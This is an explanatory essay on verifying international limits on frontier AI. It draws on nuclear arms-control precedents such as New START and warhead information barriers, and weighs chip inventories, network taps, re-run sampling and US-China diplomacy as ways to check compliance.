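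The United States and Russia stopped inspecting each other's nuclear forces under New START in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and the inspections never resumed. The two countries extended the treaty by five years, but Russia suspended its participation before the extension ended, alleging American violations (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). The treaty expired in February 2026. Satellites can still count silos, but neither country can now inspect the other's missiles to count the warheads they carry.

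### Confirming a warhead without seeing it

A treaty that limited warheads in storage would need inspectors to confirm that an object in a container was a real warhead. Detectors can do this because plutonium gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies. But a full reading would also reveal details of the warhead's design, which no nuclear state will show a rival.

An information barrier takes a full reading of an object but shows only the answer. For example, a computer in a sealed box checks whether the object contains more than an agreed amount of weapons-grade plutonium, lights a green or red lamp, and erases the reading. American laboratories demonstrated a prototype to Russian officials in 2000, during talks that also involved the International Atomic Energy Agency, but no treaty has yet used one to confirm warheads.

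The host fears that a box built by the inspectors would secretly record the reading, and the inspectors fear that the lamp on a box built by the host would always turn green. They can reduce both risks by building several identical boxes from simple parts. The inspectors choose one at random to use and take another home to pull apart. The box used near the warhead stays with the host.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to verify a nuclear warhead without recording its secret design. Suppose neutrons passing through a genuine warhead would give counts of 300, 700 and 500 in three detectors. Before the inspection, the host secretly loads the detectors with 700, 300 and 500. If the warhead is genuine, all three finish at 1,000, and the inspectors learn nothing about its shape. A fake that gave 400, 700 and 500 would bring the first detector to 1,100.

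The host could try to cheat by loading the detectors to suit the fake. To prevent this, the host has to prepare two sets. The inspectors toss a coin to decide which set to use on the object and which to use on a warhead they have picked from a deployed missile. They catch a cheating host half the time in one round, and about 99.9 per cent of the time over ten rounds.

### The same checks for AI

AI inspectors would also want to confirm facts without seeing secrets. The available methods differ in how much they reveal and how close they are to working:

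| Method | What it can detect | What it exposes | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Chips that left a factory but appear in no declaration | The size and location of data centres, including military ones | Possible now for new chips; harder for those already sold |
| Data-centre inspection | Missing, extra or swapped chips at a known site | Layout, suppliers and security | Possible now |
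| Network taps | Training disguised as ordinary use; large files leaving | How busy the site is, and possibly users' data | Ordinary taps exist; ones that both sides trust need engineering |
| Re-running samples | False accounts of a training run | Code, data and weights, to whoever repeats the work | Research |
| Secure enclosures | Attempts to open or alter machines | Little about the work, but inspectors need access to the building | Seals and cameras exist; large enclosures need development |
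| Hardware both sides have checked | Hidden functions in the checking equipment | The design of that equipment | Research and joint testing |

A chip inventory is the AI version of New START's list. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose combining factory records with mandatory reports, power monitoring, surprise inspections, intelligence and whistleblowers. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

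Inspectors at a chip factory would have a harder job than those at Votkinsk, because pocket-sized chips are much easier to smuggle out than missile stages several metres long. The factory could also underreport its output. If it gets 44 working processors from each silicon wafer and reports 40, it can divert one in eleven without leaving a gap in the paperwork. Inspectors could check the reported count against deliveries of high-bandwidth memory if they also had access to the memory factory.

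Inspectors visiting a data centre could count its chips but could not see what the chips were doing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that a person in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools. The consultants of 1946 doubted that inspectors could judge what a nuclear plant was for, and a visit to a data centre reveals much less than a visit to a nuclear plant.

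Network taps could help countries tell whether chips are training a model or running one. Training keeps thousands of chips constantly exchanging data, while ordinary use mostly keeps traffic within small groups of machines, so the volume of traffic alone gives a fair idea of which is happening. A tap that limited the outgoing cable to 10 megabits a second could also slow theft, since copying a one-terabyte model would take more than nine days. The cable could still carry about 300,000 tokens of text a second, enough for a great many users. But the limit would not stop a host that could open its own machines from copying the model onto a drive and carrying it out.

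amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, also lists power monitors and proofs of secure erasure. To check for erasure, an inspector fills a machine's memory with random numbers and then demands some of them back at short notice. Random numbers can't be compressed. If a machine with 640 gigabytes of memory can quickly return any part of 640 gigabytes of them, it has no room for a hidden model. The test says nothing about a copy in the next building.

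Inspectors could check a training run by repeating small parts of it. The developer saves the model at intervals and gives the inspectors a fingerprint of each saved version. This is a short number that would change if anyone altered the file, but from which the inspectors can learn nothing about its contents. Suppose a 90-day run has 10,000 segments of about 13 minutes each. The inspectors pick 60 at random and re-run them from the declared code and data. If the developer had falsified 5 per cent of the segments, the inspectors would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of catching at least one. The re-runs would use 0.6 per cent of the original compute.

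Even an honest re-run of a computation doesn't match the original exactly, because chips working in parallel add numbers in varying orders, which slightly changes the rounding. Researchers have to allow for these differences and still catch cheating. Whoever repeats the work also needs the code, the data and the weights, which neither government would give the other.

Harack and colleagues propose protecting secrets much as an information barrier does. Simple verification devices in each country's data centres would record what the chips did and send the records to a separate data centre that both countries had checked. That centre would test the records against the agreed rules and report only whether the work complied. Enclosures with seals and cameras would reveal any attempt to tamper with the devices. The devices could use older, simpler chips than the AI machines do, so each country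 could take apart a random sample, as inspectors might with a warhead detector. Neither country would have to show that an Nvidia or Huawei processor with tens of billions of transistors contained no back door.

Some researchers conclude that countries can't yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but could after about five years of serious effort. Their estimate assumes that developers can train large models across small, scattered sites and that algorithms will improve quickly, both of which make verification harder. It is still a forecast, because no two rival governments have tried such a scheme, and the five years would start only once someone funds the work.

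Some of the technology is already in use between parties that trust each other more than rival countries do. Lawfare describes a pilot in which OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic used confidential computing for oversight, and argues that the approach could be applied at scale today. A British institute checking a cooperative American company has much less to fear than Chinese inspectors would, because the company has no plan to attack the machines. Still, the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) stresses that developers' own reports can't replace outside checks, and even a modest system of checks would improve on such reports.

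Chinese researchers have shown interest too. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong calls for tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. She adds that cryptography can prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), a paper by twelve Chinese and Western authors, starts by turning broad aims into checkable claims. For example, a promise to train AI safely is too vague to inspect, so it could be replaced by a promise to run nothing above 10²⁷ FLOP at listed sites. The paper describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Audits and inspections would presumably count as oversight, re-running samples as proof, and taps or enclosures as infrastructure.

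Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing. They also discuss how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust. The 1988 experiment supports starting with this research, because scientists could try the equipment on an unimportant model before either government had to accept limits.

### 100,000 declared chips and 5,000 hidden ones

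Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips, each about as fast as an H100, and hides another 5,000. With cooling and the rest of the machine, each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, so the hidden ones need 7 megawatts, roughly as much as 6,000 American homes. The chance of catching them depends mainly on where they are:

| Check | Hidden in the declared building | Hidden at a secret site |
|---|---|---|
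| Complete chip inventory | Shows 5,000 chips too many | Shows 5,000 chips too many |
| Inspection of 60 chips chosen at random | About 95% chance of finding one | No chance |
| Power monitoring | Shows 5% more power than expected | Helps only if somebody suspects the site |
| Taps, re-runs and enclosures | Work only if they cover the hidden machines | See nothing there, but might catch weights leaving the declared site |
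| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Might find them | Might find them |

A country that wanted to cheat would probably use a secret site, so its rivals would have to rely on the chip inventory and the people involved to detect it. The inventory can reveal missing chips only if their number is larger than the error in the records. If factory records covered about 100,000 chips and were off by 3 per cent, the error would be about 3,000 chips, so 5,000 missing chips would be noticeable. But in a country with two million chips, 5,000 would be only a quarter of one per cent, and breakages, resales and bad paperwork could easily account for them. Chips sold before the inventory began would be the hardest to trace.

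Suppose 50 people know about the site, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance a year of telling someone abroad. The chance that at least one talks is then about 39 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent over three years. In a secret military programme, fewer people would probably know, and they would probably be less willing to talk.

Using 5,000 chips to train a model from scratch would take:

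| Training compute | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft | 6 days |
| 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about what DeepSeek-R1 used | 24 days |
| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Belfield's figure for GPT-4 | 4 months |
| 10²⁷ FLOP, the limit in MacAskill's draft treaty | 16 years |

A country could therefore use the hidden chips to do serious damage within a week if the limit were strict. It could not use them to overtake the joint project under MacAskill's looser limit unless it found much better algorithms.

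Inspectors have months to find a secret training run, but they may have no time to find a stolen copy of the joint model, because the hidden site could start running it the day the file arrived. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each needs 13 H100s just to hold it, or 16 with some working memory. At 16 chips per copy, the hidden site could run about 312 copies, each serving many users at once. Inspection alone won't be enough, so a joint project between rivals would also need to keep any member from ever having the whole model.

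### A project with both the United States and China

Belfield thinks a joint project between the United States and China is neither feasible nor desirable. American policy supports him on feasibility, because a joint project would require the United States to share hardware that it is trying to keep from China. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Chinese president Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

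A joint project that included China would bring each country's engineers close to the other's best methods, and the cases of Fuchs and Khan show how much one well-placed person can take away. But excluding China would let the race continue. People who mainly fear a Chinese lead will agree with Belfield, while those who think the race itself could end in catastrophe have reason to accept more leaks.

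Harack and colleagues rate agreements to pool resources as verifiable today, because a joint institution normally shows its members what it is doing with their contributions. Their precedent is the European Coal and Steel Community, in which France and West Germany put industries essential to war under a common authority a few years after fighting each other. Such verification only covers the pooled resources, so each rival would still have to check whether the others were running a second project outside the pool.

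Under the MIRI draft, members would first stop nearly all outside projects. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its initial Executive Council. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². EFAI, the small European laboratory, will have enough compute in a year for 140 times the upper limit. Inspectors would have continuing access to the chips, and nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Members would also restrict research on better algorithms and use interviews and whistleblowers to enforce this.

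The 16-chip limit works well against training, since 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But 16 chips are just enough to run one copy of a trillion-weight model. The draft would therefore do much less to stop people from running models they have already downloaded, and its supporters intend people to keep using existing AI.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would last perhaps a couple of years. They accept that their plan gives up the American lead and that inspections might leak secrets. They also say the political will for the plan does not yet exist.

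The draft puts a joint project last, making a cautious, globally monitored development project one of the conditions for lifting the halt. This order makes practical sense because the countries would already have counted their chips and let inspectors in, so a hidden rival project would be harder to run. But they would have to accept the most intrusive checks before getting any benefit from working together.

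In a July 2026 paper, Finke considers how such a halt should end. None of the eight treaties or treaty families he reviews defines when its purpose is complete. Most only explain how a dissatisfied member can leave. He recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the halt by two years or end it.

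A member could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. He wants members to have time to respond if a country outside the agreement starts building one. The notice period gives less protection against a member that leaves, because that member already has its data centres. With 100,000 chips, it could finish a training run on the scale of GPT-4 about six days after the notice expired.

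Finke thinks members could easily tell whether a global project existed, but he rates the idea poorly on precedent and on preserving national sovereignty. The project might become more powerful than any of its members. If the halt could not end until a particular country joined, that country could keep everyone else under the limits by refusing. Either China or the United States could do this if it was content with the halt and the other wanted it to end.

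He also mentions proposals in which members hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can stop that infrastructure by withholding the keys. He assumes members won't have such keys, which leaves reputation as a country's main reason to comply, and reputation was not enough to preserve New START.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China and the United States have so far agreed to talk and to warn each other. They held their first AI dialogue during trade negotiations in the United States in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported a proposal that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. During Xi's state visit later that month, the two presidents agreed to set up a regular dialogue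 on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But at the September meeting Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

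After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the pledge will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

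The pledge would also be the hardest part of these agreements to check. Harack and colleagues think sharing knowledge about AI risks is verifiable now, within political limits, but expect only limited verification of AI weapons even after five years of work. An inspector can count missiles on a submarine, but can't easily tell whether an officer considered a computer's recommendation or just pressed the button. Either government could break the pledge by changing software, and the other would probably not find out until a war.

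None of this gives either country a part of the other's AI or a right to inspect it, but the dialogue could become the place to prepare for inspections. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends using it to develop joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures, as one of more than 20 proposals. Leading figures at the major AI developers asked the US government in July to support work on tools for pacing AI development, according to amodo. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have tariff cuts and a trade truce to settle.
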